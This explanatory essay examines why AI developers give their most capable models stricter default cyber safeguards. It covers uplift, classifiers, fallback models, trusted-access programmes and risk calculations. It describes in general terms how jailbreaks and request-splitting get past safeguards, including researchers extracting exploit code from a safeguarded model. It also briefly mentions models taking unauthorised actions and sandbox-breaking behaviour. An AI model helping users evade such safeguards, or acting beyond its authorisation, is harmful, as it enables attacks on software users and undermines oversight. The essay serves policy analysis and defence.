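# Why more capable AI models get stricter cyber safeguards

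## Cyber misuse and the safeguards against it

Cyber safeguards are measures AI developers use to stop or limit the use of their models in attacks on computer systems. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) no longer apply the same safeguards to every model. The models best at finding and exploiting software flaws usually have the strictest limits for ordinary users.

Some critics of this approach argue that developers should give wide access and watch for abuse, because defenders need the strongest tools too. Others would withhold a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready. Much of the disagreement is about facts that are hard to establish: how quickly offensive skill is rising, how much attackers have gained so far, whether the safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them, and how much legitimate security work they block.

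### The course of an attack

Most software contains mistakes, and some of those mistakes, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider make the program do something its owner did not permit. Security workers call a vulnerability a zero-day if the software's maintainers do not know about it and so have not fixed it.

Before a vulnerability can cause harm, someone has to build an exploit, meaning working code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or control. This can be much harder than finding the flaw, because well-protected software has several barriers, and an attacker may need to combine two or more vulnerabilities to get through them all.

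A successful exploit often gives the attacker access to one machine, which may not be the one they want. From there, the attacker looks around, gains more permissions, moves to other machines on the network (lateral movement) and sets up a way to return. The damage tends to come last and may include data theft, ransomware that locks files until the victim pays, destruction, or interference with a physical system such as a water plant.

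Real attacks skip stages. For example, an attacker can use a stolen password instead of an exploit. Attackers also don't need a zero-day. Anthropic points out in a July 2026 post on the cyber safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 that people can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report, or from the patch that fixes the flaw. Anyone slow to install the patch is then exposed.

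An AI tool that helps with only one stage of an attack leaves the attacker to do the rest. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that its strongest models could handle several stages, from reconnaissance to lateral movement, as well as finding and exploiting flaws.

### Why the same skills serve defenders

Attackers and defenders do much of the same work, which is why people in the field call it dual use. A company protecting its code has to find the vulnerabilities before somebody else does, and it searches for them the same way an attacker would. Often the company also needs an exploit, because a long list of suspected flaws is of limited use to a busy maintainer until someone shows which ones an attacker could use. Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems, carry out most of the steps of a real attack.

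OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, to examine part of Google's Chrome browser. They found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that an attacker could have combined, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. A criminal who made the same discovery could have used it to attack Chrome's users. Such discoveries are no longer rare. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, its partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws with one restricted model.

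According to Anthropic, a penetration test differs from a crime in who does the work and under what authorisation. Safeguards can't easily distinguish the two because they rely mostly on the text of a request, and a criminal can claim to be a penetration tester.

The overlap between offensive and defensive work is only partial, though. Writing ransomware helps attackers far more than defenders, while installing patches hardly helps attackers at all. The hard cases lie in between, and they include much of the daily work of security professionals.

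### Capability, uplift and harm

The argument for limiting a model is usually based on uplift, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do with other available tools. People discussing AI and cyberattacks often confuse uplift with the model's capability or with the harm that results, but one of these can be high when another is low.

Capability is what a model can do in a test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 published vulnerabilities in the company's CVE Rediscovery test, which is named after the public catalogue of known flaws. This is good evidence of skill, but anybody could have looked those flaws up, so finding them again gave attackers nothing new. The uplift to attackers depends on whether the model can use the same skill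 to find unreported flaws.

Uplift also changes with time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If an attacker had tricked a model into finding the flaw then, when the example assumes no other tool could, they would have gained a great deal. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would add nothing. A model's uplift can therefore shrink after release, without any change to the model, as rival models and free tools gain the same abilities.

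If a model produces many candidate exploits and only a few work, someone with expertise still has to pick them out, so a raw count overstates the uplift. Uplift also depends on the user's skill, since a model may help a novice a lot while giving an expert no new information. Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways around its safeguards gives its top mark for uplift only to outputs that reach expert level or greatly speed up experts.

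Harm to victims depends on factors outside the model, such as whether anyone with a motive uses it, whether the targeted system's owner has installed the security fix, and whether defenders notice the attack in time. A model could offer attackers large uplift but cause little harm because nobody got past its safeguards. A criminal can also cause harm using a model that provides no uplift, if a free tool would have done the job equally well. In that case, taking the model away would not have saved the victim. So neither a high test score nor a news report of an attack involving AI is enough to establish how much attackers gain from a model.

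### The layers of safeguards

Developers use several safeguards together because they expect each one to fail sometimes. They worry mainly about jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, and especially about universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It says it aims to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

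The developer first trains the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of its coding tool Codex, gives stealing credentials as an example of what the model should refuse.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that check a model's requests, outputs or internal activity and can block a response. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the two that OpenAI uses for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fast classifier scans every conversation. The second follows the model's internal activity while it is writing, and can pause a suspicious answer and pass it to another model, which decides whether to release it.

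Anthropic deliberately sets its classifier cut-off to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin gives more protection but also blocks more programmers who are doing nothing wrong.

Instead of refusing a blocked request, a company can pass it to a less capable model, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done. OpenAI sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, and Fable 5 hands flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. This fallback is meant to give harmless users a decent answer while limiting the help available to harmful ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest requests.

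An attacker can split a job into many innocent-looking requests, so checking each one alone can miss misuse that shows up when they are reviewed together later. Anthropic therefore introduced a rule that it would keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that by November 2026 the company was letting some eligible customers opt out.

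Monitoring can lead to action against a user's account. At OpenAI, suspicious behaviour can trigger an automated review of the user's other conversations, then a staff review, and finally a suspension or ban.

Trusted access works in the other direction: it gives vetted defenders a version of a model with fewer cyber restrictions. Anthropic runs three levels of it, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

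- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID.
- Red Team Access, for organisations only, adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development.
- Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

Anthropic prohibits some uses at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and can withdraw access if it sees a breach of its rules. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels. Blue removes the outer checks from a general model, and Red provides models trained specially for security work.

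OpenAI tested how often different versions of its model completed a set of advanced security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with all its safeguards and 2.0% with the outer checks removed under Daybreak Blue, so its trained refusals were enough to stop nearly all of these requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. This internal test measures whether a model answers when asked, not what a determined user could extract by jailbreaking it.

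Most of these safeguards work only if the developer runs the model on its own or a partner's computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer cannot monitor its use or ban accounts, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals.

### Defaults and the models

Default safeguards apply to users who have no special approval. They matter so much in this debate because a developer knows almost nothing about most of its users, so the same defaults have to suit both students and thieves. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) described the defaults on the company's generally available models as conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work".

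Anthropic's two top products, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, illustrate what a default is. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted and is available only to approved organisations. Both grew out of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 to Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that look after critical software. When Anthropic enlarged the programme, it explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for general release. Fable 5 followed on 9 June, with safeguards that Anthropic now judged sufficient. A US government directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline later that month, and they returned on 1 July (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back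 with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). Anthropic kept the split in version 5.1 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) and in the current version, 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Opus is a separate, cheaper line, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* presents Opus 5 as a model for everyday use.

In OpenAI's newest generation, GPT-6.2, Astra is for demanding professional work and Sol is for everyday use, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The GPT-6 generation also has a Sol and a Luna. OpenAI provides separate "Cyber" versions to security workers. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils "Daybreak"* described three levels of access for GPT-5.5 in May 2026, the third being a Cyber model. OpenAI launched the latest Cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, according to Riley (2026),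 in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. GPT-5.6 Sol began as a limited preview under a government access process that OpenAI said should not become the long-term default. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" on its own scale of cyber capability, and it went to Daybreak organisations before paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

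Google's Gemini 4 is also a family of models. In October 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, which covered a model then open only to selected users. It published a report on Gemini 4 Neon in November.

| Model | Developer | Released | Who could use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | Early 2026 | Codex users; identity check for high-risk security work | OpenAI |
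| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Tolomia |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | By May 2026 | General users; fewer limits for vetted defenders | C# Corner |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | By June 2026 | General users | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Fable: everyone. Mythos: Glasswing partners first | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Late June 2026 | Limited preview; wider release by August | OpenAI |
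| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Between June and October 2026 | General users | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September 2026 | Everyone; Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners | Axios |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | Daybreak organisations, then paying ChatGPT customers and developers | Axios |
| Gemini 4 | Google | Carbon 28 October, Neon 18 November 2026 | Carbon: selected users at first. Neon: general users | Artificial Analysis |
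| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Everyone; Mythos 5.2 by application | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | Paying ChatGPT customers, education users and developers | Rojas |

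## The case for stricter defaults on stronger models

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that default safeguards should get stricter as a model's offensive skill grows. Neither company sets its reasons out as a formal argument, but they overlap enough to combine into one:

1. The strongest models could give attackers substantial uplift. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic warned that such models can make cyberattacks "substantially easier and cheaper to commit". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".
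2. A stronger model attracts more attempts at misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as "uniquely attractive to malicious actors".
3. Safeguards can't stop every attempt, but better ones make successful misuse rarer and more expensive.
4. On a stronger model, the harm from letting an attacker through outweighs the cost of blocking more harmless work.

If all four premises hold, the strongest model should have the strictest defaults, and vetted defenders can get fuller access separately. The same reasoning supports lighter limits on weaker models. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues more generally that a model needs heightened protection against misuse only if it can cause severe harm.

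OpenAI has another reason to be cautious with Astra. A model with these skills could cause damage by taking unauthorised actions itself, even if every user were honest. Limits on what users may request do little to prevent this. The argument here, however, concerns misuse by people.

### What a stronger model adds

Weaker models can do much of what a strong model can do for an attacker. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report led to the US government directive that took the model offline. Anthropic tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the lightweight Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in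 that result. If the result is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no new capability, even though Fable 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had ever made generally available.

Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but thinks it's beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix the rest. Focusing on tasks where Fable 5 is ahead makes the premise about uplift more plausible but narrower, so it no longer supports blocking everything to do with security. The argument also applies only while Fable 5 stays ahead. Shortly before its launch, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release models of this class with fewer protections within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

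Some evidence suggests that the strongest models can do more than repeat known work. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently published flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During the test, the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

The argument depends on a developer being able to tell which of two models is stronger, and the answer can vary with the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. On Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 131 of 250 trials and Mythos 5 in 221. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated attacks against whole networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Opus 5 somewhat looser defaults than Fable 5, a decision that the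 exploit results support but the network results make harder to justify.

### How harm could jump

A small gain in skill could produce a large gain in completed attacks, because an attack can have many steps and fail at any of them. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and that the steps are independent, so success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at another. If the model succeeds at each step with probability r, its chance of completing the attack is r³²:

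- With 90% reliability per step, 0.90³² is about 0.03, so about 3% of attacks succeed.
- With 98% reliability per step, 0.98³² is about 0.52, so about 52% succeed.

These numbers are illustrative. The failure rate per step falls to a fifth of what it was, while the number of completed attacks rises about fifteenfold. Someone who tested only single steps would see the score rise from 90 to 98 and might conclude that little had changed.

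The independence assumption is an oversimplification. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a single hard one can stop a model that is good at everything else. In one of AISI's simulated networks, Opus 5's best attempt reached step 22 of 23 but didn't finish.

The calculation also leaves out recovery from mistakes. If a model can retry each failed step once, with the same odds, the 90% model gets through each step 99% of the time and completes about 72% of attacks, while the 98% model completes about 99%. The better model's lead shrinks to a factor of 1.4. In practice, retries will often help less than this, because a second try may fail for the same reason as the first and a failed step may alert the defenders.

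The jump is smaller on CyScenarioBench, a test from the company Irregular that includes these complications. It consists of simulated operations in which later stages depend on earlier ones and the model has to recover from errors. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 solved 47.0% of the challenges used and Opus 4.8 solved 24.4%. That is about double the success rate, a serious change but much smaller than a fifteenfold increase.

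Lower costs can also cause a jump. If a criminal expects to extort $5,000 from a small firm, an attack that needs $20,000 of skilled labour isn't worth it, but one that costs $1,000 is, and the same goes for every similar firm. (These figures are invented too.) Costs have been falling. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI found that Astra needed far fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to build exploits (tokens are the units of text that users pay for).

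Users also need less expertise when a model is more reliable. When a weaker model gets a step wrong, an expert can fix it but a novice can't. Better models could therefore allow more people to carry out an attack, although a novice would still need a motive and, for extortion, a way to collect the money without getting caught.

Both companies pay particular attention to what models can do without supervision. Ten criminals who can each guide two attacks at a time can run 20 at once. If the model needs no guidance, the limit is how much computing they can pay for and how many accounts they can keep open. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets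 when given only a general goal.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a similar division. Models in the lower tier can help with known techniques but still need people to complete large operations, while those in the upper tier can run operations without human help and develop new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier but still added the extra safeguards to Fable 5 because the underlying model had done so well in tests. Someone who thinks Fable 5's defaults are too strict could fairly point out that the model had not reached Anthropic's own threshold for the upper tier.

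Critics could also object that the network tests make attacks look easier than they are. AISI's simulated networks are small, have no active defenders, and start the model inside the network. AISI concluded only that Opus 5 can attack small business networks with weak security once it has access to them. That is still worrying because there are many such networks, but it doesn't tell us much about attacks on a well-defended bank.

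### Attempts, safeguards and uplift

Greater uplift means more harm from each successful misuse. The total also depends on how often people try and how often they get past the safeguards. A simple formula for the harm that remains is:

**residual harm = A × s × U**

Here A is the number of misuse attempts, s is the share that get past the safeguards, and U is the uplift from each success, measured as expected extra harm. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts, 10% get through, and each success adds one unit of harm, for a total of 100 units. If a new model gives ten times the uplift, the developer has to cut the share getting through to 1% to keep the total at 100. If the new model also attracts twice as many attempts, the share has to fall to 0.5%.

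A developer that puts its old safeguards on a much stronger model should expect more harm, even if those safeguards weren't bad. I think this is the most persuasive part of the case.

Published tests show safeguards improving by roughly this much. SC Media reported that an automated attacker in Anthropic's internal test succeeded 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.4% against Fable 5, a more than tenfold drop. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the share of requests that got past the model's own refusals fell nearly fivefold, from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. OpenAI has further safeguards behind those refusals. But Anthropic says its test tasks were mostly simple and unlike real cyber usage, and neither company's figures come with an estimate of how much uplift rose, which is needed to tell whether a tenfold improvement is enough.

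Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, offer a more careful version of the calculation. It covers lone novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and it treats safeguards as something that costs an attacker time. The yearly risk is:

**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

In this formula, a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from each success. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t. To find the model's uplift, the developer calculates R with the safeguarded model available and subtracts R with no model available.

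Safeguards enter through p(t). Suppose an attacker would make Q requests per day to an unprotected model, so that r requests take r/Q days, and that getting those requests past the safeguards takes a further E(r) days. Then:

**p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)**

For example, if a project would take an attacker four weeks with an unprotected model and evading the safeguards adds eight, the attacker has the same chance of success after twelve weeks as they would have had after four without the safeguards. Many attackers will give up before then. A developer can estimate this added time, E(r), by paying testers to get past the safeguards and recording how long they take.

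Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. Two of the assumptions fit cyber misuse badly. One is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, whereas Anthropic expects a stronger model to attract more. The other is that attempts are independent, which stops being true when somebody publishes a jailbreak that everyone can use.

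One paper simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With its example settings, risk took three months to cross the danger threshold, which would leave time for a developer that responds within one month. The paper leaves open what to do about harms that take only a few days or a few requests. Some cyberattacks could be that quick, especially if the attacker needs only one exploit from the model.

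There is little evidence that stronger models attract more attempts at misuse. Anthropic gives a reason to expect more, which is that criminals can make money from the extra capability, but it doesn't give a count of attempts. Many criminals may prefer a weaker model with no safeguards if it can do the job. Strict defaults would then reduce attempts on the strong model by sending those criminals elsewhere. Supporters of strict defaults can reply that the people who keep trying will be those who need something weaker models can't do, and that developers should worry about these people most.

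That reply makes another objection more pressing, which is that safeguards may mostly stop the attackers who would do the least harm. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that safeguards are "speed bumps rather than barricades", unlikely to stop attackers with time, resources and motivation. If so, the share of attackers who get through can be a misleading measure of the harm that remains. Suppose 90 novices would each cause one unit of harm and ten skilled groups would each cause 50, for a total of 590. Safeguards that stop every novice and no skilled group cut the share getting through from 100% to 10%, but reduce harm only from 590 to 500.

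In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it aims to bring the model's risk down to about the level of models already on the market. It doesn't claim that it can stop every attacker. Slowing an attacker down can prevent an attack if the target's owner fixes the flaw in the meantime. Delay helps much less against a patient group looking for a flaw that no defender knows about.

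### Which doubtful requests to block

A developer also has to decide how suspicious a request must be before a classifier blocks it. Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Allowing a harmful request costs H, and blocking a benign one costs B. The expected cost of allowing the request is p × H, and the expected cost of blocking it is (1 − p) × B. Blocking is better when:

**pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p > B / (B + H)**

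The figures below are illustrations.

| Cost of blocking a benign request (B) | Cost of allowing a harmful one (H) | Block if the chance of harm is above | Request with a 5% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | Allow |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | Block |
| 11 | 99 | 10% | Allow |

When H rises from 9 to 99 and nothing else changes, the cutoff drops from 10% to 1%. The developer should now block a request that is 95% likely to be innocent, because the 5% chance that it is malicious exceeds the new cutoff. Anthropic's safety margin is based on this logic.

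In the last row, the stronger model is also eleven times as valuable to honest users, so the cutoff goes back to 10% and there is no reason to block more than before. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of H to B, so stricter defaults are justified only if the harm a stronger model can do grows faster than its benefit.

Critics have good reason to doubt that it does, since defenders use the same skills. Supporters reply that B measures only what an honest user loses by being blocked. A programmer who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 may lose very little, and a vetted defender can use a less restricted model. This reply is weakest for a defender who has no special approval and needs something only the strongest model can do.

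The ratio also varies by task. It is high for writing ransomware and much lower for searching source code for flaws, since defenders usually have the code and outside attackers often don't. Anthropic allows such searches on Opus 5 but still blocks searches of compiled programs. SecurityWeek reported that the company expected about 85% fewer interventions than on Fable 5. The argument therefore supports strict limits on particular tasks better than it supports a general ban on security work.

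Developers can also use what they know about the user. A request for an exploit might have a 5% chance of being harmful if it comes from a stranger and a 0.2% chance if it comes from a vetted penetration tester. With a cutoff of 1%, the developer should block the stranger and help the tester. A developer can also be stricter with riskier users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

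Nobody knows H precisely, and uncertainty tends to favour stricter limits. If a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that H is 9 and a 10% chance that it is 909, the expected value is 99 and the cutoff is 1%, even though the lower figure is much more likely. This helps explain why OpenAI began strengthening Astra's safeguards when it could not yet rule out Critical capability. But a developer could justify almost any restriction by imagining a bad enough outcome. Uncertainty about B deserves the same treatment, because an unfixed flaw in a hospital or power company could also turn out to be very harmful.

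The amount of harmless work a developer has to block depends on the quality of its classifiers as well as on the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes how the company changed the model's biology classifier after launch so that it would trigger on many fewer benign requests. A more accurate classifier leaves fewer requests in doubt, so a strict cutoff blocks less legitimate work.

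Anthropic says it gave Fable 5 a wide safety margin, accepting more false positives, so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. In its early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. If the realistic alternative was to keep the model restricted, strict cyber defaults gave most users access they would not otherwise have had. But if Anthropic could have released the model safely with looser limits, it blocked security workers unnecessarily.

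## How Anthropic sets cyber limits across its models

Anthropic sets cyber limits for each model it releases and describes them in a system card, the safety report it publishes with the model. Between April and November 2026, it changed those limits with almost every major release. It tightened some because the new model was stronger, but in other cases a stronger model got looser limits than the one it replaced.

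### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model yet, but did not make the model generally available. Only partners in Project Glasswing could use it, and only for defence. According to SC Media, the worry was that attackers would use such a model to find and exploit zero-days before defenders could fix them. Glasswing gave defenders a chance to look for these flaws first. Anthropic restricted the model because of its cyber capabilities, although its formal policy on catastrophic risk did not require this.

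Withholding the whole model also kept its other abilities from people who had no interest in hacking, including programmers. Anthropic addressed this by launching two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, days after it enlarged Glasswing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. Fable 5 notifies users when it passes a flagged request to Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners could move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

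Anthropic can lift the safeguards for one subject and keep the others. At the June launch, it planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the same cyber safeguards that other users have.

The cyber classifiers work in two stages, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. When it flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful cyber conversations and on attacks invented by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself because it thinks these could enable widespread abuse.

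Fable 5's classifiers cover exploits and the other stages of an attack. When Anthropic ran its offensive tests with the fallback turned off, Fable 5 made no progress on them. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests, so the result shows only that the classifiers detect an attack when the user doesn't disguise it.

### Four kinds of request

In July, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains the classifiers to tell apart.

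| Category | Examples | Default on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, sending stolen data out of a network, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network, testing industrial or banking systems, "high-uplift" vulnerability finding | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts |
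| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that face the public internet, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, writing secure code, installing patches, responding to incidents, studying how a piece of malware works | Allow, apart from classifier errors |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading detection and copying data out of a network. They might do this to check whether an alarm goes off. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because they can do so much harm and are so common in real attacks. It generally reserves the prohibited category for tasks that help attackers far more than defenders.

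Blocking the high-risk category affects security professionals more, since the category covers much of their daily work. Anthropic blocked it for ordinary users because a classifier can't check who is asking or what permission they have. The Cyber Verification Program checks users' identities and permissions.

Some of the boundaries are hard to apply. Studying malware to see how it works is benign, but searching a compiled program for exploitable flaws can be high-risk. Both usually involve taking apart software without its source code, so the classifier has to infer the purpose from the rest of the conversation.

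Much online crime falls outside these categories. The cyber classifiers don't cover scams that involve no malware, or theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic uses separate classifiers for some of the topics they leave out.

### Why Fable 5 blocked so much

Anthropic blocked a large share of low-risk requests to Fable 5, although the category descriptions alone suggest the model should have allowed most of them. Its wide safety margin covered much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. For example, someone who asked which services a public web server was running could be blocked, even though Anthropic did not consider the request very worrying.

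Anthropic said at launch that it was cautious partly because it wanted to release the model quickly. With more time, it might have trained classifiers that separated harmful from harmless requests more accurately. It also expected criminals to try hard to get around the safeguards, so the coverage had to be broad. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and promised to make them catch fewer harmless requests.

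The number of harmless requests flagged rose at first. When Fable 5 returned in July after the government suspension, it had a new classifier that blocked the bypass that led to the suspension in over 99% of cases, Poireault reported. Anthropic said the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, although the company lists debugging as a benign use.

### High-uplift vulnerabilities

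Anthropic's high-risk category includes high-uplift vulnerability finding, which it defines as finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It tries to stop Fable 5 from doing this, and from finding very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. It also blocks automatic exploit generation, including for flaws that are already public.

If an attacker can find the same flaw with another model, stopping Fable 5 from finding it mainly hurts the people who would have fixed it. Anthropic also points to the long-standing view among security workers that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. The US government has generally agreed.

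One test gives a rough idea of how many flaws the rule might affect. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic said that an unnamed security firm had compared the confirmed bugs found by Mythos 5.2 with the results of other frontier models. One in six of the bugs appeared in none of the other models' results, and on that measure would count as high-uplift. The share would vary with the code searched and the models compared, but it suggests that other frontier models can find most of the bugs that even a very strong model finds.

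The rule is hard to apply because a classifier has to act before anybody knows what a search will find. The user's request would be the same whether a file contained a trivial mistake or one that only the strongest model would notice. The classifier can use clues, such as how heavily others have tested the software, but it can't measure the uplift from a flaw that nobody has found. Anthropic therefore has to block many ordinary searches or let some high-uplift ones through.

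Defenders who want help finding high-uplift flaws can apply for trusted access or use Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes for a person to review. Anthropic began running it on Mythos 5.1 in September and made it available to every customer on its Enterprise plan. Pogorelec notes that customers don't need to belong to the Cyber Verification Program to use the version that runs on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic thus lets companies without cyber vetting benefit from its strongest model, and controls the risk by limiting what the product does.

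### Opus 5: strict limits on an everyday model

Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, is the best test case for how Anthropic treats a model that is strong at some cyber tasks and weaker at others. Anthropic did not train it for security work and thinks its cyber skills came from general improvement. In a test called OSS-Fuzz, a model has to find a flaw in open-source software and begin turning it into an exploit. Opus 5 got at least as far as causing a memory-related crash in 79.4% of targets, compared with 38.5% for Opus 4.8 and 80.0% for Mythos 5. But it produced only four complete exploits, while Mythos 5 produced 13.

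Anthropic had not always restricted its general models this much. Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests, according to a note to Anthropic's June results. Less than a month before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 lighter limits. But Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on some tests, so Anthropic gave it nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5.

Anthropic based this decision on what Opus 5 could do, even though it had built the model for other purposes. If models keep getting better at hacking as they get better at general coding, more everyday models will need limits that Anthropic first designed for its most dangerous one.

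The one exception is that any user may ask Opus 5 to search source code, the text that programmers write. Anthropic argues that checking source code is a normal part of writing secure software. The block remains for compiled programs, or binaries, the form of software most customers receive.

Anthropic relaxed the limit on finding flaws, which was Opus 5's stronger skill, and kept the limit on exploiting them. This is odd if limits are supposed to follow skill, but it makes more sense if Anthropic first considers who benefits from a task. Finding flaws in source code helps defenders a great deal, while writing exploits helps attackers more. Opus 5's weakness at exploits also makes the exception safer, because someone who used it to find a flaw and got around the remaining block would have a less capable assistant for writing the exploit.

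The assumption that attackers lack the source code is false for open-source software, which they can read as easily as its maintainers can. A great deal of commercial software includes open-source code, and all 228 projects in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test are open source. For such software, defenders gain an advantage only if they search it before attackers do and users install the fixes promptly. The limit on binaries, by contrast, blocks some legitimate users. For example, a hospital that bought a program without its source code can't use Opus 5's default version to check it.

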